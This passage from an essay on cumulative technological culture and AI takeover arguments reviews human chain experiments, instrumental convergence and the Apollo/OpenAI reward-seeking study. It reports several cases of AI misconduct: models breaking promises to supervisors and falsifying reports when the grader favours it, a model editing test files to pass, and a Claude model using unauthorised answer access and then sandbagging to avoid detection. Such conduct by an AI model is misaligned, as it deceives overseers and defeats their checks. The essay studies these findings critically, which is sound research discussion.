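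Their result contradicts the Lille finding, but it doesn't show that understanding caused the improvement. Someone who inherits a fast wheel sees what a fast wheel looks like, so the improvement may have caused the understanding. Tests of the skill that are separate from the task provide more helpful evidence. *The cortical thickness of the area PF of the left inferior parietal* (Federico, Reynaud and colleagues, 2022) describes two such tests, both done with pencil and paper. In one, people answer questions such as which of four nails would be easiest to hammer in. In the other, they work out which solid shape matches a flat pattern. In several chain experiments with paper planes and wire towers, scores on these tests were the best predictor of how well people did, while tests of general reasoning and creativity did not predict it.

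The same group also tested what happens when copying is difficult. In *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, Osiurak, Claidière and colleagues passed on only partial or degraded information about a physical system, and chains of participants still improved it. Blind copying would do badly with less to copy, so people must have filled in at least some of the gaps themselves.

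### The Gothenburg replication

In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) ran the wheel task for a third time, with 90 people in 18 chains. Everyone after the first person in a chain received a written theory as well as two arrangements. Six chains followed the Lille rules. In another six, the experimenter asked each person twice to explain their reasoning, and in the last six, people passed on their two best arrangements instead of their last two. These changes to the rules made little difference. Wheels got faster in all three groups and came close to the maximum speed by the fourth person.

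The more interesting result was that the link between understanding and wheel speed depended on how Högberg and colleagues measured understanding. They used the ten pairs of wheels from Lille, without the "no difference" answer, and also marked the written theories out of four, with up to two points for inertia and two for centre of mass. The theories improved by about 0.4 points per person from the first to the fourth, and people with better theories made faster wheels. Scores on the ten pairs rose only slightly and had no detectable link with wheel speed or with the quality of people's theories.

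The researchers think scores stayed flat in Lille because participants practise building wheels but are tested on comparing wheels that someone else has drawn. If they are right, the flat scores are weak evidence that participants' understanding didn't improve. A cook who knows how to rescue a sauce may still be poor at guessing from two recipes which will taste better.

The written theories are also an imperfect measure of understanding. Each person read a predecessor's theory before writing their own, so people could copy a good theory down the chain, just as they could copy a good arrangement. Theories and wheels both improved along the chain, so they would be correlated even if neither affected the other. The fifth people in the chains wrote worse theories than the fourth, although their wheels were still fast. Högberg and colleagues attribute this to low motivation, because the fifth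 people knew that nobody would read their theories.

They conclude that social learning, technical reasoning and a broader ability to think about causes are inseparable and probably evolved together. They also argue that the task records only what people do, not how they think. The participants worked through a screen, and at first many did not notice the real wheel in front of them. All the participants were literate and Western-educated. They could not invent anything, and mostly ruled out bad arrangements from a fixed set.

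These criticisms seem right, but they also count against the first conclusion, because an experiment that can't test thinking can't show that two kinds of thinking are inseparable. Even if they are inseparable in people, who learn from others from birth, another kind of learner might have one without the other.

Specialists haven't settled this question. A 2024 review of experiments on culture, *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution*, still accepts the Lille result. It says that accurate causal understanding is unnecessary and that "all that is needed is selective copying of successful solutions".

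### Do people need teachers?

In the simplest version of the Lille wheel task, only ten numbers passed from one person to the next: eight weight positions and two speeds. This is social learning in the sense that the numbers came from somebody else, but nobody had to like, trust, admire or even meet anyone. AI systems can exchange records like these too. So even if Boyd and Derex are right about what drives improvement, it doesn't follow that improvement needs human social feelings.

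Perhaps teaching and watching are more important for things that people make by hand. Zwirner and Thornton (2015), in *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, asked 190 people to make baskets that could carry as much dry rice as possible over five metres. Each person had 13 everyday materials and five minutes to build. There were ten chains of six people in each of three groups:

- One group could examine earlier baskets and learn how much rice each had carried.
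- Another could watch earlier people at work, but did not learn how well the baskets did.
- In the third group, people who had already built a basket came back to give advice, without touching the materials.

A further ten people worked alone and made six baskets each.

The baskets improved in every group, and the amount of rice they carried did not differ reliably between groups. The last basket was better than the first for all ten people working alone, for eight chains that examined baskets, for eight that watched and for seven that had teachers. Zwirner and Thornton conclude that teaching and imitation are useful but not essential, and that people can learn a lot by working out how somebody made a finished object.

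Teaching did help people make sturdier baskets. After the first basket in each chain, only one of the 50 baskets in the taught chains broke, compared with ten in the chains where people watched, 14 in the chains where people examined baskets and 15 among the people working alone. Taught chains also made six of the ten best final baskets. Advice may have warned people about weak handles and bad joints that they would otherwise have discovered only when a basket broke.

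The people working alone succeeded, which also shows that the task was easy, since accumulated technology is supposed to be beyond any lone inventor. People seem to depend more on teaching for harder skills. Zwirner and Thornton describe an experiment in which beginners learned to make stone tools in chains that started with an expert. Spoken teaching improved the beginners' work, but watching someone make tools or examining finished ones did not. Skill declined along the chain even with teaching, though more slowly.

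People also need a reason to make the effort. Participants in Lille earned money for fast wheels, and part of their pay depended on how well the next person did. In Gothenburg, the last participants, who had no successor, gave weaker theories, which suggests that having a successor can itself be a reason to explain something well. This human motive affects whether people share what they know, and a different sort of learner could have a different motive or none.

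### What happens in the brain

If people use technical reasoning even when they learn from others, it should be detectable in the brain while they watch. The Lyon group associates it mainly with an area called PF, on the left side of the brain, a little above and behind the ear. Damage there can make it hard for patients to use both familiar and unfamiliar tools. In the study by Federico and colleagues, students with a thicker cortex in this area did better on the pencil-and-paper tests, although thickness accounted for only about 12% of the variation in their scores.

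Bluet, Reynaud and colleagues (2025), in *The technical-reasoning network is recruited when people observe others make or teach*, scanned people's brains while they watched four kinds of video. In the first, a person made a tool. In the second, the maker also taught, by pointing and gesturing at the important parts. The third showed only the tool at three stages of its making, so viewers had to work out the rest. In the fourth, the control, someone moved objects about. The researchers expected area PF to respond to all three kinds of tool video, and areas for reading other people's intentions to respond only to the teaching videos.

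They were partly right. Area PF was more active when people watched someone make a tool or teach than when they watched the control videos. The teaching videos also activated an area on the right side of the brain that helps people notice when someone is trying to tell them something. Bluet and colleagues suggest that a teacher's gestures direct the learner's reasoning to the parts that matter. On this account, technical reasoning and social skill work together, and teaching helps because the learner is already trying to understand.

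But area PF did not respond to the videos that showed only the tool at each stage of its making. This is awkward because technical reasoning should matter most when people work out how an object was made, and Zwirner and Thornton think people who only examined baskets succeeded by doing this. Bluet and colleagues think their videos probably explain the result, since viewers saw each stage for only a few seconds and could not take the tool apart. That may well be true, but then the experiment has not tested the most important case. Activity in a brain area also does not show that somebody has understood anything, and the researchers say further work must test this link.

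### Engineering with explicit theories

Everything so far concerns people who improve things by trial, hunch and example. Modern engineers do this too, but they also calculate. The wheel itself shows how much difference a tested theory can make. If a perfectly balanced wheel rolls on its axle without slipping, its acceleration is

a = g sin θ / (1 + I/mr²)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, θ is the slope of the track, I is the moment of inertia, m is the mass of the wheel and r is the radius of the axle. Each weight contributes its own mass times the square of its distance from the axle to I. In Lille, the positions ran from 6.5 to about 37 centimetres from the centre, so moving a weight from the innermost position to the outermost multiplied its contribution by about 33. Anyone who has this formula knows before the first try that a balanced wheel should have all its weights close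 in.

The formula also suggests changes that no participant could make, such as fitting a thicker axle. The Lyon researchers used a steel axle instead of a wooden one and said they had otherwise reproduced the Lille apparatus. According to Högberg and colleagues, the maximum speed was 230 metres per hour in Lyon and 154 in Lille. If the axle was responsible, changing it increased speed by about three times as much as the Lille chains' total gain from moving weights. Engineers often make their largest gains by changing something that everyone else has treated as fixed, which participants in the wheel task cannot do.

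The Lille finding that written theories did not help is therefore weak evidence about engineering. Each theory was a few lines written by someone who had just had five tries, and nobody checked it before passing it on. Scientific theories go through years of testing and correction by many people, and they come with methods for calculating exact answers. The finding is still a fair warning about untested theories, since people who inherited an incomplete theory stopped looking for what it left out. Lille participants with a background in physics or engineering also scored no better on the test than the others, perhaps because a theory is most useful to someone who has measurements and time to calculate.

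The way people write a theory down also affects what others can do with it. Hohol, Wołoszyn and Brożek (2021), in *Making Cognitive Niches Explicit*, argue that both sides of the debate concentrate too much on what happens inside individual heads. Their best example is Greek geometry, in which mathematicians used a small, fixed vocabulary and put letters on their diagrams to connect them with the text. The same steps therefore always led to the same result, and readers could reuse part of one argument in another problem. Readers could follow a proof without meeting its author, though the people who developed this way of writing worked together in informal networks.

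Explicit theory thus makes understanding more important than it was for the wheel, and it lets learners get much of what they need from other people's writing instead of their company. These experiments can't show how far that goes, because every participant, including those who made their baskets alone, had spent years learning language, numbers and the use of ordinary objects from other people.

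## Would an AI need a wish to dominate?

People who build tools have ambitions as well as skills. If humans came to control the planet partly because they wanted to, an AI that was excellent at designing and building tools but had no such wish might leave humans in charge.

### Intelligence without ambition

In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argue that being intelligent doesn't by itself make an animal or a machine want to dominate others, just as having horns doesn't. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, and the goal has to come from somewhere else. In animals it came from natural selection, which built a survival instinct into even the simplest nervous systems. Intelligence also helped our primate ancestors gain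 rank and have offspring, so people now tend to associate it with dominance. AI systems did not evolve by natural selection, so Zador and LeCun conclude that they can be intelligent without a survival instinct and can serve whatever goals people give them.

Zador and LeCun draw some of their evidence from other clever animals. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, and female orangutans don't seek dominance. Male elephants, however, often fight for dominance, because only the strongest get to mate. Zador and LeCun conclude that the drive to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

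Steven Pinker similarly argues that people who fear an AI takeover are projecting the psychology of an ambitious male primate onto intelligence. LeCun has since compared future AI to a politician's staff, who are often smarter than the politician but mostly don't want the job. He expects engineers to design AI that likewise doesn't want to take charge.

Commercial pressure strengthens the objection. Customers want software that does as they ask, and developers retrain or abandon models that don't, much as breeders kept the dogs that didn't bite. So machines would lack a drive to dominate and would also have been selected for obedience over a long period.

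Much of this is right. Intelligence alone doesn't seem to produce ambition, and the elephants are a fair counterexample to the claim that it does. But the elephant and orangutan examples are about rank within a species. The second species argument is about what happens between species, and a female elephant that has never competed for rank can still flatten a farmer's maize.

### Displacement as a side effect

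Humans displaced most other species without wishing to rule them, much as the dam builder in Stephen Hawking's example floods an anthill to generate electricity. People have destroyed the habitats of insects that no one had yet named, so they can't have been trying to dominate those insects.

The usual reason to expect an AI's goals to conflict with ours is instrumental convergence, the idea that many different goals give an agent reasons to do the same few things as means to them. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later gave it this name. Money, energy, computers and information help with almost any goal. An agent is also less likely to reach its goal if someone switches it off or gives it a different one. So an AI with a harmless-sounding goal could have reasons to gather resources and stop people from interfering, without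 valuing either for its own sake.

In the AI Impacts essay on counterarguments, Katja Grace gives an example of how compatible goals can still lead to conflict. One person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. Both would be satisfied if everything were a red cube, but if each project might fail for lack of energy, the two people are rivals for energy.

The same reasoning weakens LeCun's comparison. A staff member who badly wants a law passed, and knows that the boss will block it, has a reason to go around the boss even if they do not enjoy power. Dictators have often started out as trusted subordinates. An AI with goals of its own might do best by being helpful for years, because people would then willingly give it more authority. Good behaviour would therefore be weak evidence that its goals were harmless. It would not be evidence of hidden goals either,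 because a harmless AI would behave the same way.

### Bensinger's argument about plans

In the MIRI essay, Rob Bensinger argues that the danger of advanced AI comes from the plans that very ambitious tasks require. He thinks it is a misconception that the danger comes from something murky about "agents" or self-awareness, so his version of the argument doesn't depend on the AI's psychology.

He asks us to imagine all the plans that anyone could write down, and to pick one at random, with the odds depending on its length. All we know about the plan is that it would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technological goal. His example is inventing fast-running whole-brain emulation, which means software that reproduces the working of a human brain. Bensinger thinks that pressing a button to carry out this plan would very probably kill everyone, for three reasons:

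- The task is so hard that success usually requires knowledge and technology that could do many other dangerous things.
- A plan is more likely to work if it includes gathering as many resources as possible and removing potential threats.
- People are potential threats, since they could build a rival AI with a different plan. Their bodies, and the food, water, air and sunlight they need, are also resources.

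If this is right, how dangerous a plan is doesn't depend on whether the AI that has it also has feelings such as ambition. The same plan would be just as dangerous if someone found it in a drawer.

But nobody will choose plans at random. Bensinger accepts that plans made by people are a special case, because people's values and ways of thinking largely overlap. His argument therefore also depends on the claim that current machine learning is on track to produce systems whose plans are more like random ones than like those of a civilisation of human geniuses. He thinks this holds even for systems that learn by imitating people, since a system can model humans without being like them, just as it can model clouds without being a cloud.

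This further claim is the weakest part of the argument. A language model trained on human writing starts out proposing plans much like the ones people propose, and its developers then train it on tasks that people have chosen. That leaves a far narrower range of plans than Bensinger's random draw. His best answer is that novel science goes beyond anything in the training examples, so habits learned from them may not carry over. He may be right, but that is a claim about how training generalises, not about plans as such. He also doesn't say how hard a task must be before most successful plans become dangerous, and designing a slightly better pump is presumably not hard enough.

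### What kind of goal leads to conflict?

According to the replies to Zador and LeCun, an AI could acquire dominance without a drive to dominate, but it would still need goals of a particular kind. It would have to care about results far enough ahead to make gathering resources worthwhile, and pursue them in new and unexpected ways. Its goals would also have to differ seriously from people's.

Grace's counterexample to the need for resources is a player in a timed chess game. If the player cares most about winning that game, they should not spend the time acquiring wealth to invest in better chess-playing. Whether gaining resources is worthwhile depends heavily on how patient the agent is. If an agent values a result half as much for every year it has to wait, a ten-year project to gain resources is worthwhile only if it leads to a result more than 1,024 times better than the one available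 now. If the agent's valuation falls by only 5% a year, the later result needs to be about 1.7 times better.

People rarely have goals a hundred years ahead, so Grace doubts there is much commercial reason to train AI systems with such goals. But a ten-year goal may be long enough to give an AI a reason to gain resources, and companies want help with projects that last that long. If an AI can gain resources quickly, even a much shorter goal could be enough. A chess program that could take over a nearby computer in a second would have a reason to do it even in the middle of a timed game.

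Grace describes a spectrum of how single-mindedly an AI would pursue its goals, starting with a thermostat. A better thermostat might also control the windows. A system much further along the spectrum might upgrade the house, buy research and build a mining empire, all to keep one room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Only systems towards that far end have a reason to take over everything. A system made of a huge number of rules such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north" could tidy a house reliably without looking for new ways to do it.

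Grace thinks the market may prefer AI systems that are far from maximally goal-directed. Employers often prefer people who follow rules predictably to people who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. An AI that runs a supermarket chain might behave like a person trying to make the chain profitable, and so never think of manipulating everyone's brain.

Some writers expect such systems to make themselves more consistent over time, because inconsistent preferences waste effort. Grace replies that a muddled system might correct itself in a muddled way. For example, a system might prefer apples to bananas, value bananas and oranges equally, and prefer oranges to pears but pears to apples. If it notices a problem with oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, its preferences are still circular.

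Grace also questions whether an AI's values would be different enough to matter. Humans disagree too, and most selfish people behave tolerably because it is in their interest. She compares learning values with learning faces. Someone who tries to list the features of a face from memory might leave out the nose, but image generators that learn from photographs almost never do. She makes one serious exception for a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the values its developers want.

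Part of this is out of date. In 2022, Grace described one possible future in which most economic demand was for systems like the early GPT models, which turn an input into an output and stop. Companies now sell agents that work on long tasks by themselves. She is still right, more generally, that each of these requirements is a matter of degree, and nobody has measured how fully an AI would have to meet them before it became dangerous.

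### Goals that nobody chose

With current methods, developers have less direct control over what AI systems want than Zador and LeCun assume. In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task, another process scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Developers choose the tasks and the scoring, and the system ends up with whatever tendencies score well.

These tendencies sometimes differ from the ones the developers intended. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a well-known example in which an agent was supposed to collect a coin in a video game but learned to run to the right instead. Nobody could tell the difference during training, because running to the right led to the coin.

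Brown and Young (2026) studied this sort of mistake systematically in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on more than 100 sequences of one or more tasks, then tested them in over 250 environments unlike those used in training. They found that salient features of the environment drive how agents generalise. This helps explain how an AI could acquire an unintended goal, but an agent that runs to the wrong end of a level is not seeking power.

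AI systems haven't been through natural selection, but they do go through another kind of selection, which favours high scores instead of survival and offspring. This process seems most likely to produce a drive to score well.

### How Apollo and OpenAI tested for reward-seeking

Højmark and his colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and at OpenAI tried to measure such a drive. They call a model "reward-seeking" if its behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its work. This is hard to detect, because a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that follows its developers' intentions whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

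The experiment separates them by changing the model's beliefs, in three steps:

1. The researchers used a language model to write thousands of fake memos, news articles and academic papers. In one set, the grader prefers a particular coding style, such as double quotation marks, and another authority prefers the opposite. A second set reverses the two preferences.
2. They trained one copy of the model on each set.
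3. They gave both copies the same coding tasks and compared the results.

The other authority was the users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, an invented European law. The documents described only what each authority wanted, so that the model had no examples of AI behaviour to imitate. The researchers used documents rather than stating the preferences in the instructions because a capable model might have recognised a test and done what it thought the testers wanted.

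Their measure of reward-seeking is

gap = ln(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂ / (1 − R₂))

where R₁ is the share of solutions with double quotation marks when the grader prefers them and the other authority doesn't, and R₂ is the share when the preferences are reversed. A gap of zero means that it makes no difference who wants what. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

Højmark and colleagues checked the measure by training three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python exercises, the measure identified the right authority each time. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to how they trained that version, partly because gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader.

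The researchers then applied the method to four saved stages of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. All four came from one long run of reinforcement learning without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the earliest stage to the latest, whichever authority the grader conflicted with. The gap between two other authorities changed comparatively little, so the later models had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

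### Keeping a promise to a supervisor

Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then found that it could finish its coding task only by using the tool. One set of documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other set said the reverse. This is how often each version broke its promise:

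| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

When the grader rewarded finishing the task, the odds of a broken promise roughly doubled for the early version and rose nearly 70-fold for the late version. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model could avoid a bad outcome by falsifying a report to regulators.

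The late version already broke its promise about as often before the researchers gave it any documents, so telling it that dishonesty pays explains little of the 87%. The larger change came from documents in which the grader wanted honesty. The model then mostly kept its word, even though the leadership in those documents wanted the task finished. This is encouraging in one sense, because the behaviour was easy to change, but it also means that the model's honesty depended on what it had been told about the grader.

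The researchers found a stronger preference for the grader in models that had learned to cheat. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b that passed coding tests by editing the test files. On short Python exercises, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 33 percentage points for the ordinary model and 86 for the cheating one. The increase was smaller for a second model, Kimi K2.5, from 2 points to 15.

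### Would more training make models seek reward more?

One reason to expect reward-seeking to grow is that it is useful for many kinds of task. If a model practises on 100 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one of them gets reinforced about 1% of the time, while the habit of working out what the grader will reward might help with all 100.

*Physics of RL* turns this idea into a toy mathematical model. In the model, reward-seeking can win out even if it is very rare at the start, as long as the training is varied enough. The variety required is roughly a power of how rare reward-seeking was at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a more general mathematical account of why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make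 a trait more or less common, so researchers can use it to test arguments like this one.

Varied training could plausibly strengthen reward-seeking, since that habit works on every kind of task. But if the graders are good, trying to do what the user asked also works on every kind of task, so varied training would strengthen both habits. Reward-seeking would have the advantage only where graders reward something other than what people wanted, and how often that happens depends on how carefully developers write their tests.

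The evidence from real models is also mixed. The o3 result comes from a single training run, and the rise was small and inconsistent on two of the four main sets of coding tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes an attempt to reproduce the o3 result with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training. The effect did not appear. This was a project for a short course, and Højmark and his colleagues had warned that a negative result with a new model might only mean that the fake documents needed more work. But that warning makes their claim harder to refute, and the Olmo result is a good reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning has this effect.

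### From pleasing a grader to seeking power

The o3 experiments count against part of Zador and LeCun's objection. OpenAI's researchers did not set out to build a model that puts its grader ahead of its developers, but training seems to have produced one. So an AI can acquire a drive that nobody meant to give it, without natural selection. But this drive is a wish to please, which makes the late version of o3 resemble LeCun's loyal staff member, though its loyalty is to the grader rather than the developers.

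None of these experiments tested whether models seek power. The tasks were mostly short programming exercises, and the measure counted things like quotation marks, broken promises and false reports. The models could not acquire money, computers or authority that would outlast the task. A model may break a promise to finish its work without having any plans beyond that work.

The results also don't show why a model wants to please its grader. It might value a high score for its own sake, or it might want the score in order to avoid modification or gain influence later. Højmark and colleagues say their definition doesn't distinguish between these motives. A model that valued the score itself might accept human control for as long as people kept giving it high scores, though in an extreme case it could try to take over the scoring. A model that wanted the score in order to avoid modification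 or gain influence would have the long-term goals that instrumental convergence requires.

The closest thing to instrumental convergence in their review of other evidence is a case that Anthropic reported in 2026. A Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model didn't need any love of power to take something useful without permission and try to avoid being caught. But it did this for one task, and a single case can't show how common the behaviour is.

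Apollo Research treats it as an open question whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default, and says in its *Apollo Update May 2026* that tests of today's models can't answer it. A more direct experiment would let models keep money or access after a task ended, and vary how useful these would be later. If models took more when it would help them later, without being told to, that would be much better evidence of power-seeking than a preference for the grader's quotation marks.

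## Would an AI with human-level technical ability inherit humanity's advantage?

An AI whose goals conflicted with ours would need better tools than people have to prevail through technology. Rob Bensinger argues that once an AI could do science and engineering as well as skilled humans, it would very soon do them far better and gain a decisive advantage. Katja Grace replies that human success never came from individual intelligence, so an AI that matched or somewhat exceeded a clever person would not achieve much by itself.

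### Bensinger's argument

People can do astrophysics and category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, with brains that evolved to solve other problems. In the MIRI essay, Bensinger concludes that evolution happened to produce a general ability that makes all the sciences possible. A machine with the same ability could do them all too.

He gives several reasons to think that such a machine would not stay at the human level for long:

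- Human working memory is very small. People can barely multiply smallish numbers in their heads, while a machine could in principle hold thousands of complex mathematical structures in mind and see how they connect.
- Evolution had no chance to optimise brains for science, but engineers can optimise an AI for mathematics and engineering directly.
- Software scales with computing power, which human intelligence doesn't. Developers also use far more computing power to train a model than to run it, so a company that can afford to train one can probably afford to run a great many copies.
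- People don't seem to be near any limit on how well it is possible to think. Scientists have sometimes taken decades to make technically simple advances.

Bensinger also points to AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go. Within about a year, Go programs went from losing every match against the weakest professionals to beating the best players. He expects AI to improve similarly quickly in science. He says any one of these advantages might be enough for an AI to surpass human scientists, whereas an AI that only matched them would have to reach a narrow range of ability and stay there for years.

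Bensinger accepts that the AI might be bad at physics at first because, like many clever people, it had never learned any. In *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, he also says that MIRI has never written a canonical account of why STEM-level AI would be so powerful, but he expects some developers to be able to build an AI capable of a decisive strategic advantage within five years of the "invention" of STEM-level AI. He dates that invention to the moment when a developer correctly sees that it could build STEM-level AI within a year.

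These are good reasons to think an AI would overtake any individual scientist, but they are much weaker support for the claim that it would overtake science as a whole, which consists of millions of people with computers, instruments and libraries. Go is also an unusually favourable example, because a program can play millions of games against itself and find out at once who won each one, while a chemist has to wait for the reaction.

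### Alice and Bob

In her reply, in the AI Impacts essay on counterarguments, Grace imagines Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average person in America today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can have drinks from across the oceans, furniture and electronics. The intelligence of Alice and everyone who lived between them, rather than Bob's own, produced most of what he has. Bob also benefits from better coordination through banks and the internet, whereas the most Alice might have is an occasional meeting of several tribes.

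This argument applies the cultural account of human success to AI. Grace summarizes what unaided human intelligence achieves as "A piece of rope after millions of lifetimes." She says that if an AI has only human-level intelligence, we should expect it to do about as well as Alice.

Grace also doubts that intelligence becomes a huge advantage once everyone has access to the same knowledge, because geniuses today live much like other people. She estimates very roughly that someone with an IQ of 130 earns $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ. An AI twice as smart as any human would therefore get a larger share of the technology that anyone can buy, rather than technology that was twice as good.

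Alice's case is convincing, but the earnings figures are weaker evidence. They compare only people, so we can't infer from them what would happen if something with abilities well outside the human range had access to the same libraries. They also measure income, and inventors often capture little of the value of what they invent.

### The Manhattan Project

Grace thinks that people who expect an AI to invent its way to power quickly are confusing what one human can do with what a human society can do. Her example is the Manhattan Project, in which about a hundred thousand people took several years to produce the first atomic bombs. She argues that their success is no reason to expect something somewhat smarter than one person to make a better weapon, and that anyone who expects this is wrong "by a factor of about a hundred thousand".

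John von Neumann, a mathematician whose quickness astonished other great scientists, worked on the project, and it still took years. Grace accepts that a few individuals may have saved the project an enormous amount of work, but she suspects that these were mostly the people who ran it. She concludes that greater intelligence probably won't lead to society-sized inventions unless the AI is itself the size of a society.

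Her factor of a hundred thousand is too large if it is supposed to count thinkers. Most of the people on the project built and ran the plants that produced uranium and plutonium. That weakens her number but helps her argument, because it means that faster thinking would not have brought the bomb forward by much. Suppose that thinking takes up a share f of a project's time and that an AI does this part s times faster. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

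1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about how suddenly AI will overtake people. In a 2021 debate between them, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that could think some thoughts 10,000 times as fast as before. If thinking takes up half of a project's time, that speedup makes the project only twice as fast. At 90%, the project becomes about ten times as fast, and at 99.9%, about 900 times. Bensinger's argument is therefore strongest in mathematics and programming, where almost all of the work is thinking.

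Nate Soares objects to measuring capability by headcount. In a passage that Bensinger quotes, he says 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers would let him do a lot that a million hours by six-year-olds would not. He adds that getting 90% of the way to understanding how a molecular machine would work doesn't produce a machine with 90% of the effect. Some problems do need better thinkers rather than more of them. But software engineers differ from six-year-olds largely because they have spent years learning what other people worked out, so the example partly supports Grace.

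### Reading, copying and sharing

Grace's argument applies fully only to an AI in Alice's position, and no modern AI is. Developers train language models on a large part of what people have written, so the models start with much of the knowledge that Alice lacked. Grace agrees, and her best guess is that AI systems will easily do better than humans at extracting information from humanity's shared stock and at coordinating. In that case, she says, the mistake about individual intelligence might make little difference to the conclusion.

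The concession matters more because AI systems can be copied. Each human physicist takes about 25 years to raise and train, but once a company has trained an AI physicist, it can start another copy as soon as it has a free computer. A hundred thousand copies would match the scale of the Manhattan Project, at least for the intellectual work. Grace explicitly leaves room for this by limiting her argument to a small number of AI systems that are somewhat smarter than people.

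Under Joseph Henrich's model of Tasmania, an AI society would be much better than a human one at keeping what it knew, but not necessarily better at finding anything new. A computer can copy a file without any loss, so α, the typical learner's shortfall, could be zero. Even a single learner would then keep the skill, and the population threshold below which the Tasmanians may have lost their tools would disappear. But improvement in the model comes from β, the variation between learners. Identical copies that all tried the same approach would have a very small β, so even a hundred thousand of them would improve slowly.

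Researchers can test whether copies of a model would share their findings. Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, ran groups of five copies of the same model. Each copy had to predict the outputs of eight hidden mathematical functions and could look up only eight points on each. The copies worked alone in some runs and had a message board in others, but the researchers didn't tell them to use it or say who else was there. All five had the same eight functions without knowing it, so a group that pooled its results could have up to 40 points per function.

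Always guessing zero scores about 0.5 on this task, and perfect prediction scores 1. Google's Argon 4 scored 0.629 alone and 0.943 with the board. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, gained a little over 0.1 each. The other ten models gained little or nothing, and several of them never posted a message. Models that scored higher alone tended to post more.

This was a small exercise in pooling data, and five copies of one model working on identical tasks had an obvious reason to cooperate. Eichhorn and colleagues also cite an earlier test in which agents were told to coordinate their changes to a program, and talking did not reliably help them. Still, Grace's guess about coordination looks right for at least some models, and the best ones coordinated without being asked.

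### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

People also have a great deal of unwritten knowledge, which researchers call tacit knowledge. Grace mentions habits and customs that people copy from each other, and factories, whose owners benefit from the builders' intellectual work even if nobody has a full record of it. The explorers Burke and Wills could read, but they died because they lacked tacit knowledge. Grace expects that AI systems could acquire it too if people give them the same opportunities to learn on the job.

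Developers now write down some of this know-how for AI agents as "skills", which are reusable procedures that an agent can call up when needed, often with small programs attached. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) traces the idea from early systems in 2023, which stored pieces of code, to platforms in 2026 that hold hundreds or thousands of shared skills.

Skills, which are a few pages of instructions for an agent, give a rough idea of what models fail to learn from reading. *SkillsBench* (2026) found that agents with skills written by people outperformed agents without them by 18 to 25 percentage points, depending on the model and software. The instructions would not have helped so much if the models had already learned everything useful in training, though part of the gain may come from a close fit between the skills and the test tasks. *SkillsBench* also tested skills that models had written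 for themselves. Fresh copies of the models given these skills did 8 to 12 points worse than copies with no skills.

Models do much better if they can practise. Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, built a system in which an agent improves a skill over several rounds:

1. It tries the tasks with the current version of the skill and studies the records to see what went wrong.
2. It writes one or two new versions and tests them.
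3. A separate reviewer, which can't see the agent's reasoning, accepts or rejects each version.
4. The agent chooses which version to build on, or stops.

The instructions for this method are themselves a skill, so the agent can use the method to improve them. On 83 tasks, agents had a pass rate of 60.7% with the resulting skills and 56.4% with skills that people had written. When Tao and colleagues left out this self-improvement step, the pass rate fell to 55.9%.

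This is a small example of cumulative technological culture among machines, since each version builds on earlier ones and other agents can use the result. The agents recovered know-how they had not learned in training, without a teacher. But they needed tasks where success could be checked automatically, quickly and with little effort, and few tasks in a factory can be checked that way. The underlying model also stayed the same, and an improvement of about five points from better methods is far from the runaway growth that some people expect from self-improving AI.

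Other results from 2026 suggest that this kind of learning is not automatic, and that agents often fail to use knowledge available to them. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports that a Claude model succeeded on 55.4% of tasks when the researchers loaded the right skills for it and on 51.2% when it had to choose which of them to load. When agents had to search a collection of 34,000 skills that excluded the ones written for the task, they did little better than with no skills. *SimSkill* (2026) argues more generally that most agents in use gain little from experience. Those without lasting memory start every session from nothing, and those with it mostly accumulate records without getting better at the work.

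*TerraLingua* (2026) describes simulated societies of AI agents that could make things, leave them for others and build on what they found. Some of these societies developed rules and institutions and kept improving on earlier creations. Others collapsed or stagnated, depending on the pressure from the environment and the limits on the agents' abilities. So AI systems can accumulate culture, but putting many of them together is not enough.

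### One stock of technology or two?

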